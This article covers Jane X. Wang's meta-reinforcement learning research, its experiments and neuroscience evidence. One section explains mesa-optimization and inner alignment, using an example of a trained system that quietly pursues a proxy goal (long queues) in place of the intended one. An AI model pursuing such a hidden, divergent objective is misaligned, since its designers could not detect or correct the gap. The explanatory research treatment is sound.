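# Jane X. Wang's meta-reinforcement learning and its bearing on learned inner optimization

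## Jane X. Wang's career and the ideas her work builds on

Jane X. Wang is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, whose work combines machine learning with the neuroscience of how animals learn. She is best known for meta-reinforcement learning, in which researchers train a neural network by reward on many related tasks until it can learn a new one without further training. Wang is first author of the 2016 paper that proposed the idea, "Learning to reinforcement learn", and joint first author of a 2018 paper that interprets the brain's prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system. Since 2019, some writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, have treated such results as evidence that training can produce an optimizer inside a network, perhaps with a goal of its own.

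### From physics to DeepMind

Wang received a doctorate in applied physics from the University of Michigan in 2010. According to a short biography, CogX's *Jane Wang*, she studied complex systems, physics and computational neuroscience there, then researched cognitive neuroscience at Northwestern University. In a March 2021 interview, LDV Capital's *Can Meta-Learning Unlock the Magic of AI?*, she said she felt "a little bit lost" early in her postdoctoral years and then became obsessed with artificial intelligence around 2012. She wrote to DeepMind before the company had published its first paper. The reply came about three months later and went to her spam folder, where she nearly missed it.

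She joined the neuroscience team at DeepMind and was still at the company in April 2026, the date of *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, a paper on language models by Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026). Her most recent known title is senior staff research scientist, according to Datamation's *Google's AI Just Mastered Video Games*, an article about SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games from the pixels on the screen. *SIMA 2*, by Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025), lists her as a member of the team. The author index *Jane X. Wang* lists at least 34 papers by her between 2012 and 2026.

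Wang's public remarks are mostly about science and seldom about risk. She told the software company Simpleweb that she was probably proudest of the meta-reinforcement learning work, because it showed AI and neuroscience informing each other. She also said that she liked research into why machine-learning models work the way they do. FitzGerald (2019), in *Things you only know if you're an AI research scientist*, reports her saying that symbolic reasoning was still hard for machines. In 2021 she told LDV Capital that generative models produced what sounded like remixes of their training data. She added that she had no idea how close more creative systems were, and that progress might come suddenly.

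The closest Wang has come to commenting on AI risk is recommending a book about it. In a 2020 episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 083 Jane Wang*, she discussed neuroscience and her attempts to evolve altruism in groups of learning agents. Brain Inspired lists *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on the problem of controlling AI, among the books she recommended, though this is weak evidence of what she thinks about the problem. She appears to have made no public statement on mesa-optimization, the alignment idea that people most often connect with her papers. Other people drew conclusions about alignment from her work, notably in an online forum debate in 2020.

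### Reinforcement learning, by way of lunch

Suppose an engineer's firm sends him to a different town every month. Each new office has two canteens nearby, and each canteen's lunch is either good or bad each day. He does not know how often each one is good. He can eat at only one a day, and he wants as many good lunches as possible before he moves on.

Researchers call this a bandit task, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, and they call the options arms. It is a small case of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A good lunch is a reward of 1 and a bad one a reward of 0. In longer tasks, the system usually gives later rewards less weight. It tries to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The engineer's policy is the rule he uses to make today's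 choice from what he has seen so far. Two examples are "go back after a good lunch, switch after a bad one" and "always take the nearer canteen".

Researchers usually measure a policy in a bandit task by its regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. If one canteen is good on 80 per cent of days and the other on 50 per cent, each visit to the worse one adds 0.3 of a good lunch to his regret, so six such visits in a month add 1.8. Some regret is unavoidable because he has to try both places to find out which is better, and the difficulty is deciding how long to keep exploring.

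One simple way to learn is to keep a running estimate V of how good each canteen is and to correct it after every visit:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α sets how far each error moves the estimate. With V at 0.5 and α at 0.1, a good lunch raises the estimate to 0.55. A high α suits a town where the cooks change every week, and a low α suits one where nothing changes, because a single bad day there is probably bad luck.

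The formula doesn't specify where a learner stores V. A neural network can store it in its weights or in its activations. The weights are the strengths of the connections between the network's units. Training sets them, and they ordinarily stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the signals passing through those connections while the network runs, and they change from moment to moment. In the engineer's case, the weights correspond to habits built up over years of postings, and the activations to what he has in mind this month about these two canteens. Many networks process each input separately and keep nothing from one to the next. A recurrent network feeds part of its own activity back into itself at each step, so it carries an internal state forward. Wang's early papers use a type of recurrent network called an LSTM ("long short-term memory"), which has internal gates that control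 how much of that state to keep and how much to overwrite.

Wang's 2026 paper deals with a practical consequence of the difference between the two stores. A language model can use a fact flexibly when the fact is in its prompt, and therefore in its activations. It often uses the same fact less flexibly when training has put it into the weights. A model that has learned "A is the director of B" may fail to say who directed B. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models trained only to predict the next word scored close to zero on such reversed questions. Training that sometimes hid A and made the model fill it in raised accuracy on invented facts about fictional celebrities to 86.4 per cent for one kind of model and 45 per cent for another. The two models also differed in size and design, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the training methods. When the training never hid A, accuracy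 fell back to zero.

The three researchers then examined the repaired models' internal representations. The models seemed to store each fact as two separate entries, one for each direction, rather than as a single entry they could read both ways, although the test could detect only linear relations between the entries. The mechanism behind the models' good behaviour was less general than the behaviour alone would have suggested.

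### Learning to learn

After a dozen postings, the engineer should be better at this, even in a town he has never seen. Perhaps he has noticed that the two canteens usually compete for a single good cook, so when one is bad the other tends to be good. He can then learn about both from one bad lunch. Because he has learned something about how to learn, he can settle in a day or two instead of two weeks.

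In her review *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), Wang calls this meta-learning. She says that learning gets faster with experience because the learner acquires inductive biases, which are assumptions about what new problems will be like. In the LDV Capital interview, she gave the example of programming languages. The first takes a long time to learn, but the second and third come quickly to someone who already understands loops and data structures. She also named two drawbacks. Learning a learning process takes longer than learning a single problem, and the acquired assumptions help only with problems that share the structure they are based on. A meta-learned system may do something nonsensical when it faces something wholly new.

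The idea is much older than deep learning. The psychologist Harry Harlow reported the classic animal experiment in 1949. In 1996, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering described a program that changed its own way of learning and kept the changes that increased its rate of reward. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell trained an LSTM that could then learn new mathematical functions from examples without changing its weights.

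Harlow's monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects. The same object hid a reward on every trial, whatever its position, and after six trials a new pair replaced them. The best policy is to guess on the first trial, then stay with that object if it hid the reward and switch if it didn't. This gives an average of 5.5 correct choices out of six. After long practice on many pairs, the monkeys learned each new pair from one trial. They couldn't have learned the rule from any single pair, since the objects never came back.

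Wang's review arranges cases like this by timescale, with each slower process setting up a faster one inside it. The slowest is evolution, which over generations builds in structure that hardly ever changes, such as basic movements or an intuitive grasp of physics. Within one lifetime, an animal learns how a whole family of tasks works, as a person learns to find their way around cities. The fastest process is adaptation within a single task, such as finding one restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Her clearest biological example is the place cell, a neuron that fires when an animal is in a particular spot. Animals have an innate tendency to form these cells, but in each new environment they have to learn which cell stands for which spot.

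The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that evolution can favour fast learning itself, and Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan later demonstrated this in a simulation. When the investor Esther Dyson objected at the LDV Capital event that viruses evolve whereas people learn, Wang answered that evolution can be considered a form of learning. She counts any learning process as meta-learning if another process learns some of its parameters. She also doubted that the timescales are separate steps.

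This definition is broad enough to cover a good deal of neuroscience, which Wang sorts into three lines of work in the review. One concerns settings such as α and γ in the lunch example. Researchers have proposed that dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline regulate such settings in the brain, and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front, tracks how changeable the surroundings have recently been. Another line concerns mental frameworks that make related facts easier to absorb. Wang criticizes most studies in this area for examining only the effects of existing frameworks, when the open question is how they form.

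The remaining line of work treats learning as inference, and it bears most directly on her own networks. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about which situations are likely, and revises it as evidence arrives. If the engineer begins by thinking every success rate equally likely, then after three good lunches and one bad one his best estimate for that canteen is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. He doesn't need to remember which day was which, because the counts of good and bad lunches contain all the relevant information. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Wang cites work showing that, after enough training on related tasks, a recurrent network's activity tracks sufficient statistics of the current task and updates them nearly optimally. Training stores the prior in the weights, and the network then revises its beliefs through its activations.

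Wang writes that in reinforcement learning there is little distinction between the fastest level of learning and working out which hidden situation one is in. We could equally say that the engineer who "learns" that the left-hand canteen is better this month has recognised which of two familiar kinds of town he is in.

Machines can meta-learn in several other ways. Some methods learn a network's starting weights, so that each new task needs only a few ordinary training steps. Others learn the rule that changes the weights, or a way of representing inputs that makes them easy to classify. Wang's 2016 work is among the methods that train a recurrent network and let a learning procedure form inside it, without specifying that procedure by hand. In all of these methods, an outer algorithm learns slowly across tasks while an inner one learns quickly within each task. The review reports no new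 experiment, and its scheme is loose enough to include almost any learner with prior experience. It is useful for organizing the field, but it does not predict what kind of inner algorithm a given training process will produce.

### The vocabulary of learned optimization

The alignment literature has its own terms for one kind of inner algorithm, which come from the 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems", by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition, even though it keeps water in a bottle very well, because it does not search through anything.

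Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches for weights that score well on the measure the programmers chose. Hubinger and his co-authors call training the base optimizer and its measure the base objective. If the resulting model is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer and the objective that guides its search the mesa-objective. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", with "mesa" meaning below and "meta" meaning above. The paper's example from nature is evolution, which selects organisms for reproductive fitness. Plants mostly rely on fixed responses that evolution has selected, while humans search for ways to get what they want, which is often something other than having as many descendants as possible.

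Inner alignment is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers wanted. Suppose that in the towns where the engineer learned his habits, the better canteen always had the longer queue. A system trained there to find good lunches might end up searching for long queues instead. Nobody would notice, because both goals would lead it to the same canteen every day. The difference would show only in a town where a queue was long for another reason, such as a broken till.

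Wang's definition of meta-learning and the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer therefore require different kinds of evidence. An experimenter can establish meta-learning from behavior alone, by giving a system a series of new tasks and measuring whether it learns the later ones faster. Whether the system is a mesa-optimizer depends on what it computes to make its choice. An engineer who has settled on the rule "after one bad lunch, switch" adapts to a new town within days without comparing any plans.

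## How a network trained by reinforcement comes to run its own learning algorithm

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues described a training procedure for meta-reinforcement learning and tested it on bandit problems, Harlow's task and a task from research into human decision-making.

### The training procedure

The experimenter first chooses a distribution D over tasks. Formally, each task is a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions available in them, the chances that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. A bandit task has only one state. Training then repeats a short cycle:

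1. Draw a task m from D.
2. Reset the LSTM's internal state, so that the activations keep nothing from the previous task.
3. At each step, give the network the current observation, its last action and the reward that followed. (The bandit networks also received the step number.)
4. Let the network choose an action, and record the reward.
5. Use the recorded rewards to adjust the weights.
6. End the episode after a fixed number of steps and draw a new task.

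The choice at step t can depend on the whole history of the episode,

H_t = (x₀, a₀, r₀, …, x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, x_t),

where x stands for observations, a for actions and r for rewards. The network never receives this list all at once. It gets only the newest entries, so it has to carry anything else that matters in its LSTM state. Training looks for weights θ that maximise the expected discounted reward in an episode, averaged over tasks:

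J(θ) = E_{m∼D} [ Σ_t γᵗ r_t ]

The outer algorithm is a standard one, advantage actor-critic. The network has two outputs, a policy π (the "actor") and an estimate V of the reward still to come (the "critic"). After each action the algorithm computes the reward prediction error δ_t = R_t − V_t, where R_t is the reward that followed. It then moves the weights in the direction δ_t ∇ log π(a_t | H_t), which makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely in similar circumstances. Two further terms improve the estimate V and stop the policy from settling too early. The algorithm also carries these corrections back through earlier steps of the episode, so training can strengthen a useful change in the internal state that came long before the resulting reward. The procedure is model-free, since it never represents how a task works.

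An inner algorithm can form because no fixed choice does well across the task distribution D. If the left arm is better in half of the tasks, always choosing left yields no more reward than guessing. Training can raise the expected reward J only by making the network's actions depend on what has happened so far in the episode. After training, the researchers set the learning rate to zero, which fixes the weights, and present new tasks. Any improvement within a task must come from changes in the network's activations.

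For bandits, the paper measures performance by cumulative regret. In a bandit b, let μ_a(b) be the average payoff of arm a and μ*(b) the payoff of the best arm. Over T trials the regret is

R_T(b) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} [ μ*(b) − μ_{a_t}(b) ].

Duan, Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI published the same idea in the same month, in *RL²* (2016). They used a different type of recurrent network and a different outer algorithm. Their network played several episodes of the same task in a row, keeping its internal state between them and resetting it only when the task changed. Training rewarded the total over all these episodes, so the network could benefit from spending the first one exploring. Duan and colleagues mostly used tasks with little structure, such as bandits whose arms had unrelated rewards, while Wang's group was more interested in tasks whose structure a learner could exploit.

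### A task that needs only a count

Suppose one arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and the player doesn't know which is which. At the start, the odds that the left arm is the better one are 1 to 1.

If the player pulls the left arm and wins, the odds that left is better rise by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3. If the player loses, the odds fall by the same factor. A win on the right arm lowers the odds by that factor, and a loss raises them. The player can therefore keep a single number n, adding 1 after a win on the left or a loss on the right and subtracting 1 otherwise. The odds are always 3ⁿ, and the probability that left is better is 3ⁿ/(1 + 3ⁿ), which is 75 per cent at n = 1 and 90 per cent at n = 2.

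Say the player pulls left and wins, then pulls left twice more and loses both times. The count goes from 0 to 1, back to 0, and then to −1, so the player switches to the right arm. A win there takes the count to −2, and the right arm now has a 90 per cent chance of being the better one.

The best policy is to pull left when n is positive, right when it is negative, and either arm when it is zero. The player never has to explore for its own sake, because both arms are equally informative. Whichever arm the player pulls, each trial moves n towards the better arm with probability 0.75. The player therefore picks the wrong arm at most twice on average, however long the game lasts. Each mistake lowers the expected reward by 0.5, so the expected regret never exceeds one reward.

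A recurrent network can do this if one of its activations tracks n. The weights would hold the rule for updating the count and acting on it, and the activation would hold the count. The network needs both its last action and its last reward as inputs, because wins on the two arms move the count in opposite directions. Trained networks may do something messier, but the example shows that a simple mechanism can be enough for a task.

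### Results on bandits

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, traces the path from these experiments to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learns unfamiliar tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world about as quickly as people do, without changing its weights. It still explains RL² by the same division between slow and fast learning.

In the simplest experiment, Wang and colleagues drew the payoff probabilities of two arms independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They trained an LSTM with 48 units on 20,000 episodes of 100 trials each, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new episodes. They compared it with three algorithms that people had designed for this problem. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff, and the bonus shrinks as the arm gets more pulls. Thompson sampling draws a value for each arm from the current probability distribution over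 its payoff, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. Gittins indices give each arm a score that includes the value of learning more about it. Pulling the arm with the highest score is optimal when the arms are independent and rewards are discounted by a constant factor at each trial.

The network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but higher regret than Gittins indices. When the researchers removed the reward input, its performance fell to chance. This is strong evidence that the network was learning from reward during the episode, because its weights could not change and it had no other way to find out which arm was better. The comparison with the other algorithms slightly favors the network, though, because the published curve averages the best 5 of 100 training settings. The researchers picked those settings on half of the test episodes and measured them on the other half.

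Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern with more arms. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, their network collected 83.5 rewards on average, against 82.8 for Gittins indices, 82.4 for UCB and 76.7 for Thompson sampling. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell well behind, at 438.9 against 463.7 for Gittins indices. To find out why, they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it matched that method's score. The network could evidently run the better algorithm, but training by reward hadn't produced it.

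Wang's group next linked the arms so that their payoff probabilities always added up to 1, as in the worked example. Networks trained on linked arms performed about as well on them as Gittins indices, and better than networks trained on independent arms. On independent arms, they did worse than networks trained on independent arms. A network that has learned to treat every loss on the left arm as evidence that the right arm pays well will be misled when the arms are independent. Networks trained on easy pairs (0.9 and 0.1) also did well on hard ones (0.6 and 0.4), while networks trained only on hard pairs transferred poorly to the others.

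In another experiment, the network had to give up reward to learn which arm was the target. The task had eleven arms and allowed only five pulls. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, and the target arm, which changed position from episode to episode, gave 5. The eleventh arm always gave between 0.1 and 1.0, and the amount identified the target, so a reward of 0.2 meant the target was arm 2.

On a single pull, the informative arm is a bad choice. It pays 0.55 on average, while a random pick among the other ten pays (5 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.4. With five pulls, it is by far the best first choice, because the player can then pull the target four times, for an expected total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. A player who ignores the informative arm and tries the others one by one earns 11 on average. Half the time that player doesn't find the target and earns 5; otherwise, the average is 17. A player who guesses once,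 and pulls the informative arm only if the guess is wrong, earns about 17.4 on average.

The trained network pulled the informative arm first and the target arm on every later pull. Thompson sampling searched among the possible targets, and UCB tried every arm once even if it had already found the target. The informative arm's position never changed, so training could store it in the weights. The network had to work out the target's position in its activations in each episode. In a further experiment, the network learned faster in episodes where the payoffs changed more often.

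### Harlow's task on a screen

The researchers also adapted Harlow's monkey experiment, replacing the objects with photographs on a simulated screen. The network received the raw pixels and could turn its view left or right. It had to look at a central cross, for a reward of 0.2, and then turn towards one of two pictures. Choosing one picture earned 1 and choosing the other lost 1, wherever they appeared. Each pair stayed for up to ten trials before a new pair replaced it. The researchers tested the network on 1,000 photographs that it had never seen in training.

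Successful networks chose at random on the first trial and picked the right picture on every trial after that, as Harlow's practised monkeys had done. The networks had learned the value of an unfamiliar picture in one trial, with their weights frozen.

Most networks never achieved one-trial learning. With the best training settings, Wang and colleagues trained networks from 100 random starting points, and 43 per cent of the runs reached maximal performance with two stacked LSTMs, compared with 26 per cent with one. In the 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick report a version with six trials per pair, in which 14 of 50 networks (28 per cent) reached maximal performance. Their published learning curves average only those 14. Much of the difficulty came from the environment, since a network first had to learn to keep facing the screen and to look at the cross.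 Even so, the same training on the same tasks produced one-trial learning in only some networks.

As a control in the 2018 paper, Wang and her colleagues trained networks on a variant in which the losing picture was new on every trial, and performance was the same. The networks therefore didn't depend on seeing the same two pictures side by side each time.

### The two-step task

The most disputed result concerns a task that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues devised in 2011 to distinguish model-free from model-based control. Suppose our engineer has to take a bus to lunch. The red bus usually goes to the north canteen and the blue bus to the south one, but a diversion sends each bus to the other canteen one time in four. One canteen is good on 90 per cent of days and the other on 10 per cent.

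A man can take a blue bus, which usually goes to the south canteen, or a red bus, which usually goes elsewhere. One day he takes the red bus, a diversion leaves him at the south canteen, and lunch is good. A model-free learner would take the red bus again because it credits the action that came before the reward. A model-based learner knows the usual routes, so it would take the blue bus to get back to the south canteen. Researchers tell the two apart by measuring how often a subject repeats its first choice after each combination of usual or unusual journey and good or bad outcome. If reward makes repetition more likely after usual journeys and less likely after unusual ones, they usually infer that the subject plans with a model.

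Wang and colleagues used these same probabilities and picked a new good second-stage state for each episode. The network showed a fully model-based pattern, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. This looks like striking evidence that the outer algorithm can produce an inner one of a quite different kind.

The researchers cautioned that a model-free system with a suitable representation of its situation can produce the same pattern, and they suspected their network worked this way. They expected training on more varied tasks to lead to something closer to planning, and pointed to a 2007 study in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes approximated a planning method.

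Their caution drew on *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), which simulated two ways of passing the test without planning. A "reward-as-cue" agent learns a fixed response to the last trial's result, such as "after a good lunch in the south, take the blue bus". A "latent-state" agent keeps a running belief about which canteen is good and has a fixed habit for each belief. With the numbers above, a good lunch in the south multiplies the odds in favour of the south canteen by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a bad one divides them by 9, so the agent can track its belief with a count like the one in the worked example. It never has to consider where a bus might take it, because it has already learned the habit "south is good, so take blue".

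In 2018, Wang and colleagues returned to the task with a more demanding analysis. A first choice now led to its usual state 80 per cent of the time, and the good and bad states had a 2.5 per cent chance of swapping before each trial. They trained eight networks for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials, then froze the weights and tested them on 300 more episodes. They measured how each type of trial affected choices up to five trials later, rather than only the next choice. An earlier study had used the same analysis on rats, whose pattern, according to the 2018 paper, ruled out "an alternative, model-free mechanism". The networks produced a similar pattern. Their reward prediction errors also closely matched those of a planning algorithm (r² = 0.89) and had almost no relation to the part that only a model-free algorithm would predict.

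This evidence probably excludes reward-as-cue, which uses only the previous trial, but it doesn't exclude a latent-state habit. Akam and colleagues had found that their latent-state agent behaved very much like a planner, even under more sophisticated analyses. The comparison of prediction errors has the same weakness, because the benchmark planning algorithm also kept a belief about which state was good. A network with that belief and a fixed habit would probably produce similar errors.

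Ji-An and Mattar (2022) tested the distinction that the 2018 analysis left open, and their results support the latent-state explanation. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, they trained recurrent networks on a task of this kind and fitted several models to the networks' choices. The model-based and latent-state models fitted best overall, but only the latent-state predictions agreed with the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial. Longer training brought the networks closer to the latent-state pattern. The study is a conference abstract, so it gives few details.

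*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a later version of the task that can separate the two explanations, because the usual and unusual transitions sometimes swap. A fixed habit fails after a swap, but a planner can update its model. Both of Wang's versions kept the transitions constant, so training could build them into the weights. The 2016 suspicion that the networks might not be planning looks closer to the truth than the firmer 2018 reading that they were. The networks had learned to infer something hidden about their situation, which their outer algorithm never did explicitly, but these experiments don't show that they planned.

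### Remembering earlier tasks

Resetting the LSTM's hidden state between tasks erases what the network learned about each task, so it has to start again if a task returns. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues identified this loss of information as a drawback of recurrent networks in the slides for their 2017 talk, *Multiple scales of task and reward-based learning*. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) offered a remedy in *Been There, Done That*.

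At the end of each task, their system saves the LSTM's cell state, which holds what the network has learned during the episode. It labels this state with a description of the context, such as a barcode shown during the task. When a similar context comes up, the system finds the saved state with the closest matching context and adds it to the current cell state.

An ordinary LSTM updates its cell state c_t by combining new input c_in with the previous state, using an input gate i_t and a forget gate f_t. Ritter and colleagues added a third term for the retrieved state c_ep, with its own gate r_t:

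c_t = i_t ∘ c_in + f_t ∘ c_{t−1} + r_t ∘ c_ep

r_t = σ(W_xr x_t + W_hr h_{t−1} + b_r)

The symbol ∘ means elementwise multiplication, and σ maps each value to between 0 and 1. The gate depends on the current input x_t and the network's previous output h_{t−1}, using learned weights W and b. Adding the saved state directly works because it has the same format as the current state, so the rest of the network can already use it. When the researchers supplied it as an extra input instead, performance dropped to chance.

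They tested the system on bandits with ten arms, one of which paid with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1. An episode lasted only ten pulls. Choosing at random earns 0.18 per pull on average, so remembering the good arm helps a great deal. The researchers shuffled the pairing of barcodes and arms after each barcode had come up ten times, so the network could not memorise the pairs in its weights. The new system earned far more than the 2016 network, even when that network received the barcode as an input.

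A harder version replaced the barcodes with handwritten characters, drawn differently each time. On its first encounter with a character, the system performed about as well as the standard bandit algorithms. After a few encounters it did better than all of them, while the 2016 network showed no improvement. The weights stayed frozen throughout these tests, so the gain had to come from the saved states. The system also learned to find a hidden goal on a grid of 16 squares, and on its second visit to the same layout it took one of the shortest routes to the goal.

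Ritter and colleagues also gave their system a two-step task with reminders of particular earlier trials. They concluded that it used those memories in a model-based way, but none of the four strategies they fitted to its choices was a latent-state one, so the earlier doubt applies here too. It is also unclear how much the new gate contributes. On average, it was only slightly more open on trials where the system used a reminder correctly (0.365) than on trials where it chose wrongly (0.358). The experiments made recall fairly easy, since every task had a clear end and a recognisable label, and a separately trained network had already learned to tell the characters apart.

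## Learning without weight changes in the prefrontal cortex and in transformers

### The brain as two learners

In the standard account of reward learning in the brain, dopamine carries a reward prediction error. When an outcome is better than expected, dopamine release strengthens the connections that led to the action. This learning is slow and is stored in weights. By 2018, two kinds of findings did not fit this account well. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex tracked recent choices and rewards and used them to update values, which looked like a complete reinforcement learning system running in neural activity alone. Dopamine signals also reflected knowledge of how a task worked, which a simple model-free learner doesn't have.

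In their 2018 paper, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and colleagues proposed that one of these systems trains the other. They started from three premises, each with support in earlier research:

- The prefrontal cortex and the deeper regions it connects with (the basal ganglia and thalamus) form a recurrent network, with the same kinds of input and output as the 2016 one.
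- Dopamine adjusts the connections in this network through a model-free procedure driven by prediction errors.
- Animals face a series of related tasks rather than a single one.

This is the 2016 training procedure in biological terms, so over many tasks dopamine should likewise create a second, faster learner in prefrontal activity. This learner should explore, estimate value and adjust its choices by itself. To see how much this could explain, the researchers simulated six sets of published findings with LSTMs, freezing the weights before each test.

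One simulation copied an experiment in which people chose between two options whose chances of reward were sometimes stable and sometimes changed every 25 trials. People learned faster in the changeable periods, when old outcomes went out of date sooner. The researchers trained networks on 40,000 episodes of 200 trials with varying volatility, and fitted the updating rule from the lunch example to short stretches of the networks' choices. The learning rate α was higher in volatile periods than in stable ones, and 37 per cent of the LSTM units tracked the volatility.

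These inner learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the outer algorithm's rate of 0.00005. The gap is less significant than its size suggests, because the outer rate scales changes in weights and the inner rate scales changes in an estimate of value. The better evidence for a separate inner algorithm is that the inner rate changed with the task while the weights stayed fixed.

A second simulation concerned the knowledge of a task that dopamine activity seems to reflect. Monkeys looked at a target that appeared on the left or the right. Only one side gave juice at a time, and the sides occasionally swapped. Suppose that both targets are equally common and the left one has been giving juice. Before a target appears, the expected reward is 0.5. If the right target appears, the expected reward falls to 0, a prediction error of about −0.5. Now the left target appears but gives no juice.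 A monkey that understands the task will expect juice the next time the right target appears, so the error should jump to about +0.5, even though that side has not yet given juice since the swap. A learner that updates a target's value only from direct experience with that target would still show an error of about −0.5.

The monkeys' dopamine responses and the network's prediction errors both changed in the way that inference requires. The network's errors did so because the expected reward used to calculate them comes from the recurrent network's own value output, and training had taught that network how the two sides were linked. However, the monkeys' dopamine response was smaller for an inferred change than for one they had experienced, and the network showed no such difference.

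The last of the three simulations suggests a different interpretation of experiments that manipulate dopamine. Rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large reward. When experimenters blocked dopamine as the large reward arrived, the rats chose the risky lever less often. When they triggered dopamine after the risky lever gave no reward, the rats chose it more often. The standard explanation is that these manipulations altered the rats' synapses.

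Wang and colleagues modified their network so that the part choosing actions received the prediction error as an input instead of the reward. The safe lever always gave a reward of 1. The risky lever gave 4 with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.125, so it was worth either 2 or 0.5 on average. They imitated blocked dopamine by subtracting 4 from the input whenever the risky lever gave a reward, and dopamine stimulation by adding 1 whenever it didn't. The network's preferences shifted much as the rats' had, even though its weights were fixed. Dopamine could therefore change behaviour by giving a false signal about recent rewards, without changing any connections. But training had already made the network depend on this input, so altering it was bound to have some effect. To test whether dopamine works this way in animals or by changing synapses, experimenters would have to manipulate dopamine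 while blocking synaptic changes.

### What experiments on animals have found

A matching simulation doesn't show that the brain works this way. All six simulations reproduced results that were already known, and two systems that do a task well will tend to behave alike even if they work differently inside. In the volatility experiment, a Bayesian model with an explicit estimate of volatility also reproduced people's changing learning rates. Wang and colleagues looked only for qualitative resemblance, and most of their simulations treated the prefrontal cortex as one uniform network, although its regions differ. Their training method also sends corrections backwards through earlier time steps, which real neurons are not known to do.

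The three premises are therefore enough to produce the effects, but other mechanisms might produce them too. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) went further in DeepMind's announcement of the paper, writing that the simulations show that dopamine-like reward conveys information about the structure of a task. That is a fair claim about the artificial network, but it was still a hypothesis about the brain.

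The paper offered ways to test its theory. If dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to implement a learning algorithm, disrupting dopamine during early training should stop animals from developing the planning-like behaviour seen in the two-step task. If the dopamine signal's information about task structure comes from prefrontal value estimates, damaging or silencing the prefrontal cortex should remove that information. The paper also suggested using the activity of trained networks to predict neural activity in the same task.

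Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing the two-learner idea directly, in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. They studied mice that licked to the left or right for water. One side was more likely to give water, and the odds changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. The mice had to follow these changes from trial to trial within a session, which was the fast learning, and they got better at it over weeks of sessions, which was the slow learning.

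The orbitofrontal cortex is a part of the prefrontal cortex that represents value. The team gave its neurons a protein that, under blue light, blocks an enzyme needed to strengthen synapses but leaves existing connections intact. Five mice received the light after every choice for 30 sessions, and they developed a good strategy more slowly than five control mice. In another five mice that were already experts, the same treatment on alternate sessions had no detectable effect, so they could still learn from trial to trial when this kind of synaptic change was blocked. Silencing the region's activity on about 13 per cent of trials largely removed the influence of past rewards on the next choice.

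This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because the experimenters interfered with weights and activity separately and got the pattern that meta-reinforcement learning requires. However, the lack of an effect in experts comes from only five animals, and other kinds of synaptic change, or the same kind elsewhere in the brain, could have supported their fast learning. The influence of past rewards also mostly returned on the trials after a silenced one. If orbitofrontal activity had been the only memory of those rewards, silencing it should have erased that memory, so other regions probably held a copy. The experiment did not manipulate dopamine, so it did not test the theory's account of the training signal.

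There is also some disagreement about what this region does. Hattori and colleagues conclude that it serves at least as the "actor", the part of the network that chooses. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) presents nearly the opposite conclusion, based on work in rats. Matthew Botvinick is a senior author of the 2018 theory.

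In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) studied how learning itself changes, recording from the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats for one to two weeks. The rats ran between three feeding areas with two reward ports each. Alternating between the ports of one area cut the chance of reward there by 80 per cent at each return, and moving to another area restored it. At first the rats stayed in an area until it stopped yielding rewards. Later they would leave an area where reward was likely, visit another area once, and come straight back, even when that visit had been rewarded.

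The team could read out from the neurons' activity how strongly a rat was inclined to move on. Early in training, a reward lowered this signal, but late in training the signal could rise after a reward, as it should if the rat expects rewards in the area to dwindle. In three of the four rats, it also came to drop sharply when the rat entered a fresh area, before any reward. The rule had evidently changed how prefrontal activity responded to outcomes, which is what the 2018 theory requires. But Sun and colleagues did not examine synapses, so their recordings can't show what caused the change.

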